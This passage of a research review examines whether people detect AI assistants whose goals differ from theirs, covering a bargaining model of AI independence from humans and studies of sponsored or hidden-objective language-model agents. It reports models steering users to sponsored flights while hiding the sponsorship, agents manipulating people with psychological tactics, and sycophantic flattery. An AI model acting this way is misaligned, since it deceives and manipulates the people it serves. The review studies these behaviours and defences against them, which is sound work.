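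The most serious difficulty is that people may have nothing to sell to an AI. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that a more capable party can still gain by buying from a less capable one. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself costs her $500 of work, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even though he takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI with too few computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its own goal. But this works only if people don't use up the resource the AI lacks. An AI short of energy could do better by taking the energy people need. The argument also doesn't cover the most powerful systems, which might not need anything from people or face any threat from them.

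### When AI no longer needs people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that exchange will stop protecting people as AI becomes more capable. The paper distinguishes what people would get without an agreement from how well off they were before AI existed. A bargain gives people at least as much as they would get without an agreement, but an AI that could take their land or energy might leave them very little in that case. They could then accept an agreement willingly and still be worse off than before AI.

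In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People who receive a share *x* get a payoff of 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive the resources are when people use them. Before AI, people had the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, *s* is 5, and people need only a fifth of the unit to reach the same payoff, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

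The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose it would produce *K* from all the resources with human help and *θK* without it. If it gives people a share *x* of the resources and keeps their help, it produces (1 − *x*)*K*. An AI that cares only about its own output therefore gains from the exchange only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People need a share greater than 0.2 to be better off than before, so both sides can gain only if the AI's independence is below 0.8.

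The table shows how the limit works, assuming people need a share of at least 5% to keep helping the AI.

| AI's independence | Share the AI could give up before the exchange stopped benefiting it | People's payoff from that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 |

The AI's capability, *K*, doesn't affect the limit, because it multiplies what the AI gets by the same factor with or without people. Even a vastly more capable AI could remain a good trading partner as long as it still needed people, but a modest one that didn't need them could not. Mohseni's illustrations assume that AI makes resources three times as productive, in which case people need a third of them and the limit on independence is about 0.67.

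Exchange may fail well before that limit. The table shows the most an AI could pay without losing from the deal, but an AI with strong bargaining power would pay only enough to keep people working or to stop them from walking away. On Mohseni's illustrative path, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and people fall below the pre-AI baseline when independence is only about 0.34. The extortion experiments give this some support, since powerful players obtained cooperation while taking most of the gains. But many people in these experiments refused unfair terms even when refusing left them worse off. This suggests that people could resist an AI's unfair terms too, though only while the AI needs what they withhold.

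Leverage can also come from the ability to do damage. If people could destroy a share *g* of what the AI could produce at full productivity, it would give up as much as 1 − *θ* + *g* to avoid a conflict. If its independence were 0.9 and *g* were 0.15, it would give up as much as 25%, which is more than the 20% that people need. A fully independent AI would leave them that much only if *g* were above 0.2. But this peace would depend on a threat, since the AI would do better if people weren't there. A fixed threat also weakens over time as the AI becomes more productive. Destroying 30 units of output is a serious loss to an AI that can produce 100 and a minor one to an AI that can produce 1,000.

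This is also Mohseni's answer to Salib and Goldstein. Rights to make contracts and own property support trade only while an AI values further trade more than what it could gain by breaking the rules. As the AI's need for people disappears, the gains from trade shrink to nothing. Comparative advantage keeps its independence below 1, but in this example people need it to stay below 0.8. Salib and Goldstein also expect their proposal to fail once people have nothing valuable to offer, but they are more hopeful about how long that will take.

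Mohseni assumes, without proving, that growing capability will make AI more independent, increase its bargaining power and make human threats less harmful to it. New kinds of work for people might keep AI's independence low. Mohseni also models the AI population as a single party in most results, although competing AIs would bid for human help. Competition could raise what people receive, but only up to the share 1 − *θ*, so it can't create demand for help that no AI needs.

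Economic growth gives a stronger reason for optimism. If AI made resources 50 times as productive, people would need only 2% of them. Exchange could then work until independence reached 0.98, provided that 2% was also enough to sustain human labour and institutions. Mohseni replies that the low cost of meeting people's needs doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to pay it, and that technology can only reduce the land, food and energy people need so far. An AI that didn't need people might also leave them alone, and they would then keep what they had. This seems plausible if the AI's goals require limited resources. An AI that could always use more would have a reason to outbid people for land and energy, even if it never attacked anyone.

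Without enough leverage, people stay above the baseline only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare, so its goals matter again. In the example above, a fully independent AI must give their welfare a weight of more than 0.76 out of 1 if it can produce 10 units from all the resources, and more than 0.97 if it can produce 100. These figures depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff, but the required weight approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's. People might therefore want to halt development while they still have leverage, even if both sides would gain from continuing. A promise by the AI to share the gains later would solve the problem only if something could enforce the promise once the AI was stronger.

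An AI that depends on people may not depend on any particular group of them. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do well while everyone else ended up worse off than they would have been without a deal. Similarly, the retailer needs customers but can easily survive losing one, so the shopper's threat to go elsewhere has little force unless many others would leave too.

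## Whether people can tell that an accurate system has other goals

While the shopper believes the retailer's assistant is neutral, her loyalty fits both the view that good performance is enough and the view that people withdraw when goals differ, because the two views disagree only about people who know of the difference. The incentive view also depends on people noticing when they are cheated. Only the claim that people hold back from machines regardless of the machines' goals is largely unaffected by whether people can tell that goals differ.

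### Steering without a false statement

An adviser can serve its own ends without lying, even if the listener is perfectly rational and knows the adviser's goals. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far this can go. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge.

Suppose 30% of the shop's products suit a buyer. She gains as much from buying a suitable product as she loses from buying an unsuitable one, so she buys if the chance that a product suits her is at least 50%. Without advice, she buys nothing. If an adviser recommended only the suitable products, she would buy 30% of the products.

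The shop can sell more by having its adviser recommend all the suitable products and three in seven of the unsuitable ones. Suitable products make up 30% of the range, and the recommended unsuitable ones make up another 30% (3/7 of 70%). The adviser therefore recommends 60% of the range, and half of what it recommends suits the customer. That is just enough for her to buy what it recommends, so she buys 60% of the products even though she knows that 70% don't suit her and that the adviser works for the shop.

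Honest reports can't change her average confidence across the range. She ends up 50% confident in the products the adviser recommends and certain that the rest are unsuitable. Her average is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, the same 30% she started with. The adviser raises her confidence in some products by lowering it in others, but the shop loses nothing because she wouldn't have bought those others anyway. A buyer who demands more confidence is harder to exploit. If she buys only when she is at least 75% confident, the shop can sell her at most 0.3/0.75, or 40% of the range.

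With no adviser, the buyer refuses everything and is right about 70% of the products. With the shop's adviser, she rightly buys 30% and rightly refuses 40%, so she is again right about 70%. She is no worse off, but the shop gets all the benefit of the adviser's knowledge. A buyer who doesn't know about the adviser's goal can end up worse off. If she assumes that every recommended product suits her, the shop can recommend the whole range, and she will be right about only 30% of it.

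The 60% figure depends on what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the commitment assumption. Under this assumption, the adviser fixes its recommendation rule in advance, the buyer knows the rule, and the adviser can't distort or conceal the result. Without commitment, the shop would want to recommend the remaining four-sevenths of the unsuitable products too, and a buyer who expected this would ignore the adviser. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) connects the value of commitment to whether the best rule involves chance, as this one does in choosing which unsuitable products to recommend. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which an adviser can do equally well without commitment, including some cases where the adviser's motives are obvious.

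An AI assistant meets part of the assumption, because a retailer can fix the rule in advance by writing one set of instructions for all customers. But customers usually can't read those instructions. This matters most when the assistant leaves something out. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds if the adviser can withhold information, as long as the buyer knows what it tested and can verify what it tells her. She can then treat silence as bad news. The coffee-machine shopper doesn't know that the assistant has information about noise or a reason to withhold it, so she learns nothing from its silence.

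A user also can't judge an AI's goals by how much it tells her. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, aligning the sender's preferences more closely with the receiver's can reduce how much information the sender shares.

### Language models with a sponsor

Current assistants can steer people in a similar way. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but didn't require it. The customers were simulated and didn't know all the available flights.

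In the first test, each model chose between recommending a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

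The researchers also varied the commission, from 1% to 20% of the fare, and the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000. Most models took some account of how much the extra cost would matter to the customer, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. This may be partly because some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Still, a model doesn't seem to need a precise interest in the company's profits to favour sponsored flights, since mild encouragement in its instructions is enough.

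In another test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative in 88% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues used another language model to check the replies and found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they concealed prices in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four models above to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

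Customers might not be able to predict what an assistant will do even if they read its instructions. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, though many still sometimes did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to recommend it, often doing so more than 90% of the time. An assistant could therefore fail to put customers first even when the company has sincerely instructed it to.

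These rates are for models available by early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. No real customers took part, so the rates also don't show whether a real customer would notice the steering.

### What users notice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with agents running on the language model GPT-4o. Each participant considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which was best for the person described. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist, one that was over budget and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees.

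Participants rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an agent. A neutral agent tried to benefit the participant. Two other agents had a hidden objective, and earned 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the best one. One of these two agents also had a list of psychological tactics.

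| Decision | Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchase | Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchase | Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
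| Emotional | Hidden objective | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of harmful switching for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the first manipulative one. In both sets of figures, a hidden objective greatly increased harmful choices, yet at least three quarters of participants in every group found their agent helpful. Participants could see all four options throughout, so they could have checked the advice against the details.

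Few participants mentioned an ulterior motive, but the researchers hadn't asked about one, so more people may have been suspicious. For purchases, the agent with tactics aroused more suspicion than the one without, but participants switched to harmful options about as often with either agent. Suspicion may therefore have given them little protection. However, each group had only about 39 people, and the figures don't show whether the suspicious participants were the ones who switched.

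The agent with tactics rarely invented facts. Sabour and colleagues found fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases, diversion in 23.1%, and attempts to make the participant feel good in 29.8%. Someone who checked every factual claim would have missed most of its influence.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose realistic questions to ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" Some talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive, such as promoting risky investments, and others to one with a benign hidden incentive or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The odds of moving towards the harmful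 belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive.

Many of these statements were matters of opinion, so an agent could argue for them without saying anything false. The experiment is therefore closer to the coffee-machine case than to a quiz with right answers. But an agent that encourages a novice to take large financial risks is giving her bad advice, even if its facts are correct.

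Smith, Eslami and colleagues adapted the harmful agent for a later study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), and asked people directly about its intentions. Among the 250 participants who received no warning about the agent, agreement with the harmful belief rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100. They then rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7 and the bias in its advice at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. Some may therefore have noticed a slant without concluding that the agent meant them harm.

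The 15-point shift is probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose statements that had produced the largest shifts in the earlier study and participants discussed ones they had been unsure about. The study also had no group that talked to an honest agent, so some of the change might have come from simply discussing the subject with an AI. Neither problem explains why participants thought so well of an agent designed to steer them towards harm.

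People can recognise manipulation when it is crude enough. In interviews by Smith and colleagues, 12 people often noticed that an early version of the agent was manipulating them, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. A company could do the same by testing versions of its assistant until customers stopped complaining.

Looking for manipulative tactics is an unreliable way to spot a hidden goal. In Shen and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 of the agent's replies. They agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. The team also tried four existing automated methods for judging manipulation or persuasion. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the strongest relationship was weak.

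Looking directly for a hidden goal worked better. In a sample of 17 conversations from Shen and colleagues' experiment, trained annotators rated how strongly each agent pursued a hidden incentive. Agents that had one averaged 4.5 out of 5, and those that didn't averaged 1.4. The sample is small, but it suggests that a hidden goal can be clear to someone who reads a whole conversation looking for it, which a person who wants help with her savings isn't doing.

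### When the other goal is to please

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users or flatter them excessively, can also be a misaligned goal. Someone who asks whether she treated a friend badly usually wants an outside opinion, and would object if she knew the assistant would take her side regardless. Unlike a retailer's sales target, though, this goal pleases the user. Developers can also produce it unintentionally if they train models on users' ratings and users rate flattery highly.

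Sycophancy is common among language models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

Such support is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose she is equally likely to be right or wrong in a quarrel, and the assistant takes her side 90% of the time when she is right. If it also takes her side 10% of the time when she is wrong, its support should make her 90% confident that she is right. If it takes her side 51% of the time when she is wrong, its support should make her only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.51), or 64%, confident. The assistant resembles the shop's adviser, which recommended unsuitable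 products along with suitable ones, but the user often wants the assistant to take her side.

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, those told they were justified rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

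In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants also trusted the flattering version more, rating it 8% higher for capability and reliability and 9% higher for morality and integrity. They were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They described it as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical version that way. Flattery therefore raised both competence trust and alignment trust, although it should have lowered the second. People seem to have taken agreement as a sign of good judgement and good character.

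The critical version was no more impartial than the flattering one, because it was instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking an assistant that condemned them. Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues partly avoids this problem. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in conflicts where the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. Both kinds of trust were still about 6% higher for the supportive reply. So people trusted the flattering adviser somewhat more even when the other adviser's answer was better supported, at least in imagined conflicts.

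*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar findings by Rathje and colleagues. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also rated its replies higher in quality. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which more agreement did not always bring more trust. The effect depended on the task and on how the AI expressed its agreement, so people may be able to tell that an assistant that praises everything is trying to please them.

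Flattery also makes a track record less useful. When a question has a right answer, people can see a sycophantic model fail if it abandons that answer because the user disagrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites tests with medical and mathematical questions in which models did this in 14.7% of cases. A quarrel between friends has no right answer to check the advice against, so a user who follows the assistant's advice and loses the friend may conclude that the friend was as unreasonable as the assistant had implied.

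### Accurate advice and longer use

The agents with hidden objectives were not fully accurate, so the quality of the advice changed along with the goal. Sabour and colleagues' agents argued for options that were plainly worse for the person described, and the harmful agents in the other two studies promoted beliefs that the researchers had chosen because they could mislead people.

This matters less because most participants didn't turn against the agents. People who miss the motives of an agent promoting a product that doesn't exist will probably also miss those of an assistant recommending a good coffee machine over a better one. Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment supports this. The sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and most readers didn't notice the steering. An accurate assistant may have less influence, however, because it can't invent a bargain and its true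 statements may give a careful shopper enough information to reject its recommendation.

Participants in these studies also talked to an agent for only a single session, usually about a situation with no real consequences for them, and Shen and colleagues didn't check whether beliefs had changed back hours or weeks later. Over months of use, people could start to notice patterns they can't see in one conversation, unless the agent's good record made them less watchful.

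The earlier shop example gives a rough idea of how much experience a buyer would need to detect bias. An honest adviser recommends 30% of the products and the shop's adviser recommends 60%, so each recommendation is twice as likely to come from the shop's adviser, and each rejection is 1.75 times as likely to come from an honest one. If the buyer is dealing with the shop's adviser and counts the recommendations and rejections, she will typically need about 16 products before the evidence favours bias by 20 to one. She must also know that only 30% of the range suits her, which is the kind of information she wanted from the adviser.

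Few people buy the same kind of product often enough to notice a pattern in an AI's recommendations. Wu and colleagues could measure the models' bias because they repeated each test 100 times and already knew which flight was cheaper. A customer who books one flight sees one recommendation, and would have to learn about the pattern from someone who had seen many more.

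## Whether disclosing an AI's interest changes what people do

Suppose the retailer adds a notice to its assistant saying that the maker of machine B pays the retailer for each sale. The shopper no longer has to work out whose interest the assistant serves, so the four views now lead to different predictions.

She will keep following good advice if only performance matters to her, but will follow it less if people withdraw when goals differ. If people hold back from machines whatever the machines' goals, the notice should change little, because she already knew the assistant was a machine. Telling people that a partner is a machine lowers cooperation, but that is a different kind of disclosure. On the incentive view, the notice matters if she can act on it, for example by shopping elsewhere. The disclosure experiments study advice in a single session, so they mostly test the first two views.

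### What a listener can learn from a biased adviser

A sensible listener should sometimes take account of what an adviser with a known bias says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much she can learn from an adviser who knows more than she does, wants a somewhat different outcome and can't prove that the advice is true.

Suppose coffee machines range from 0 (the simplest) to 100 (the most elaborate). The assistant knows which machine would suit the shopper best, but she considers every number equally likely. The retailer wants her to buy a machine 5 points more elaborate than the one that suits her best, and she knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the machine it wants and the one she buys. If she believed the assistant's numbers, the assistant would add 5 to each, and if she subtracted 5 to correct for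 that, it would add 10. She therefore can't believe any exact number it gives her.

The buyer can believe the assistant when it names a rough category, as long as the categories are so wide that exaggerating would lead her to buy a machine too far above the one the retailer prefers. If the retailer prefers a machine 5 points above the one that is best for her, there can be three categories: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. She buys the machine in the middle of the named category, at about 7, 30 or 73. If her best machine is at 10, the retailer wants her to buy the one at 15. The machine at 7 is closer to 15 than the machine at 30 is, so the assistant does best by naming the true category.

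The number of categories depends on the bias, *b*. At the border between two categories, the retailer must be indifferent between them, or the assistant would misreport machines near the border. This makes each category 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *n* categories, the extra widths add up to 2*bn*(*n* − 1), which must be less than the whole range. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the bias above is 1/20. The extra widths then come to 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. If the bias is 1/4, the upper of two categories would fill the whole range and leave no room for the lower one. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the shopper can learn nothing from the assistant and should ignore it.

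With three categories, she ends up about 10 points from her best machine on average, compared with 25 if she bought the middle machine without advice. But her purchases still average 50, so the retailer can't use the assistant to sell her more elaborate machines overall. If people who know about a bias still shift their choices far towards what the adviser wants, they are probably discounting its advice too little.

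This benchmark assumes that she knows the size and direction of the bias, but real notices often leave these out. It also covers only claims she can't check, and she could learn more if she could verify the assistant's facts.

### Telling people that someone profits

Greubel and colleagues tested a notice that revealed an interest but not which choice it favored. Investors received 100 units of play money in each of six rounds and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same made-up index. One deducted 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other deducted 6 units and 3%.

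An investor who pays in 50 units a round does better with the first provider. Before any growth, she keeps 91% of 48 units, or 43.7, with the first provider and 97% of 44, or 42.7, with the second. If she pays in 100, she does better with the second, keeping 91.2 instead of 89.2. The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so its movements don't affect which provider is better. Anyone could work this out with a calculator, but more than a third of the investors who had no adviser chose the worse provider.

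The others first discussed the choice with an adviser. A random draw determined which provider the adviser would promote. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to.

| Adviser | Did investors know that someone could profit? | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
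|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot, described neutrally | No | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | Yes | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | Yes | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| A participant who worked as a financial adviser | Yes | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Describing the chatbot as a bank's, with a disclosed interest, did not significantly weaken either effect.

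Investors in the bank version learned that their bank had supplied the chatbot and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus whose size depended on which provider the investor chose. They did not learn how large the bonus was (£2.50), which choice would earn it, or that the chatbot had instructions to favour one provider. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to say, if asked, that it didn't know the amount or structure of the payment.

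This is a weak form of disclosure because a bank could earn a bonus for good advice, and an investor who suspected bad advice still had to compare the fees herself. Some investors may also have overlooked or forgotten the bonus, since the two comprehension questions covered only how often they chose their payments and how much money they had. The experiment is good evidence that a vague notice does little, but it doesn't show what investors would have done if they had known which provider the bank wanted them to choose.

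The study also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the notice could have protected up to nine investors in a hundred or harmed up to seven. The researchers ran the two versions on different days, but adjusting for differences between the groups didn't change the result.

Investors should have been much more sceptical if they had understood the situation. The promoted provider was chosen at random, so the recommendation gave no information about which provider was better. Following it helped investors in half of the cases and hurt them about as much in the other half. With the bank's chatbot, the success rate averaged across the two halves was 62.6%, slightly below the rate without advice.

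Bad advice also worsened the choices of people who could choose well alone. Investors who paid in at least 67 units a round chose correctly 88% of the time without advice, but only 48% of the time when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse provider. Some of the correct choices may have been luck, since simply picking the lower percentage fee gives the right answer for payments that large.

Human advisers also influenced investors who knew about their bonus, though less than the chatbot did. The gap between the two success rates was 55 points for the bank's chatbot, 31 for ordinary participants acting as advisers and 44 for professional advisers. People may be more ready to discount advice from a human with an interest than from a machine with one, but the chatbot may also have argued better. When GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness without being told who the adviser was,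 the chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. This difference in persuasiveness accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. Every investor with a human adviser knew about the bonus, so we can't tell whether knowing about it made human advice less influential.

### Labels that identify the sponsored product

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues used a more informative notice. Some readers learned at the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and then saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. Unlike the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study, these readers knew which way the AI was biased.

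| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

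Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. With the warning and labels, the persuasive chatbot's rate of selling sponsored books was 5.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A real reduction of about 12 points would also fit the data, but even then the chatbot would have sold far more sponsored books than the search page did. The labelled and unlabelled versions ran about two weeks apart with separate groups of readers, so other differences between the groups may have affected the comparison.

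Instructions to hide the promotion made the chatbot less persuasive but made the promotion much harder to detect. A company might accept being less persuasive in exchange, since the chatbot with these instructions still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search page.

The spotting score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored. Readers who reported no bias scored zero. Readers scored only 35%, which seems strange because the sponsored books were labelled on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's recommendations. Some readers may also have felt that an openly labelled advertisement wasn't biased.

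Ignoring the labels may have been reasonable, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. When the researchers offered readers $1 instead of their chosen book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. This is some of the best evidence that good performance is enough, because the researchers disclosed the chatbot's interest without making the sponsored books worse.

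But some readers did care about the chatbot's interest. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, they offered the $1 again. Among readers who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels, although they already knew which books had sponsors. For them, the new information was probably that the chatbot had been working to influence them. The researchers also described the study as one about manipulation by AI, which may have made the book less appealing.

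The loss was small because most readers kept to their original decision, as the performance view would predict. But only $1 was at stake, so we can't tell how they would have reacted to the same discovery about a pension or a medical treatment.

### Explaining the influence during the conversation

Smith and colleagues gave people much more information through DISARM, an interface that identifies and explains an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation. In their test, 488 people talked to the agent described earlier, which had a harmful hidden goal. Of these, 238 used DISARM and 250 used an ordinary chat window. The 15.3-point shift in beliefs was measured in the ordinary chat group.

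After the agent's third reply, DISARM interrupted the conversation with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each manipulative reply showing the kind of pressure used (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might influence them and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a summary of the agent's behaviour across the whole conversation.

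With DISARM, participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the agent's goal, 78% less than without it. Their opinion of the agent also fell, as these average ratings out of 7 show.

| Rating | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| The agent was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| The agent was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
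| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

Ratings of the adviser's good intentions fell by 1.5 points, and intended reliance on its advice fell by 1.0. These ratings measure different things, and the researchers didn't test whether one fell significantly more than the other. Still, the results suggest that people can lose much of their trust in an adviser's intentions without becoming equally reluctant to rely on its advice.

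That could be sensible, since someone who suspects an adviser's motives may still want to use the advice she can check. The question asked only whether participants planned to act on some of the advice. Participants also still rated the agent as fairly capable, which gave them a reason to keep listening. The result fits a moderate version of the view that people withdraw when goals differ, in which they become more selective about advice before they stop using it.

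Learning the agent's goal afterwards had less effect on reliance. When the researchers revealed it to everyone, participants who had used the ordinary chat window rated the agent's advice 5.28 for bias, close to the 5.55 that DISARM users had given before this explanation. But their intention to act on the advice was still 3.63, compared with 3.23 among DISARM users before the explanation and 2.81 after it. Perhaps people find it easier to resist an argument as they hear it than to set it aside once it has persuaded them. DISARM users had also seen specific examples, so timing may not account for the whole difference.

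Most DISARM users did not confront the agent about its motives, and fewer than 5% of their messages challenged its intentions. About 40% of messages showed no resistance, and 28% disputed the content of its advice. Users who went along with the agent more often also tended to change their beliefs more, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

The 78% figure may be inaccurate because people who have just watched a screen identify manipulative phrases may not want to admit that the phrases worked on them. They could report a smaller change in belief than they experienced. A test of what people later did with their money would be less vulnerable to this problem.

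### Why an explanation may work better than a label

An experiment on human advisers shows that disclosure can fail even when it is clear. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, including when they know about the conflict of interest. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students acted as advisers or estimators and judged the value of six jars of money, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and in the conflict condition they earned more if the estimators guessed high.

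Discounting biased advice is hard because a listener can know that an adviser exaggerates without knowing by how much. Suppose a jar holds $18 and the adviser suggests $22. Someone guessing the amount who has learned of the adviser's conflict of interest might take off $1 and still be $3 too high. Similarly, a reader who sees a "Sponsored" label knows that the chatbot has a reason to praise a book, but not how much of its praise to ignore.

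Labels on sponsored books may also draw attention away from what the chatbot says about the other books. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot often influenced readers by adding caveats to the unlabelled books or describing them so flatly that they sounded dull. Both tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book more strongly than personalised praise did, although the researchers did not vary the tactics separately. A reader who discounted everything the chatbot wrote about labelled books would still have a poor impression of the others.

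DISARM dealt with this by marking the sentence meant to influence the user. A user could see, for example, that a reply relied on flattery and what goal the flattery served. She could then disregard that part without estimating the agent's overall bias.

We can't be sure that this is why DISARM succeeded. Smith and colleagues did not include a group that saw only a plain label, so we can only compare labels with explanations across different studies. Their agent promoted harmful beliefs, whereas the sponsored books were harmless, and people may resist more when following the advice would hurt them. DISARM also used the word "manipulative", which is more alarming than "sponsored". The warning alone might have produced much of the benefit. A study could help settle this by giving one group the warning, another the tags and a third the full explanations.

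The explanations would also be hard to supply outside the laboratory. Before each reply, the agent wrote down which tactic and incentive it would use, and DISARM read them from this plan. A company that wanted its assistant to steer people secretly would have no reason to share such a plan, and the researchers could not reliably detect tactics from the conversation alone. An honest "Sponsored" label is much easier for a regulator to require and check.

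### How disclosure changes the adviser

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. Cain and colleagues found that human advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They felt freer to exaggerate because they had warned the listener, and they had a strategic reason to do it because they expected the listener to discount their advice.

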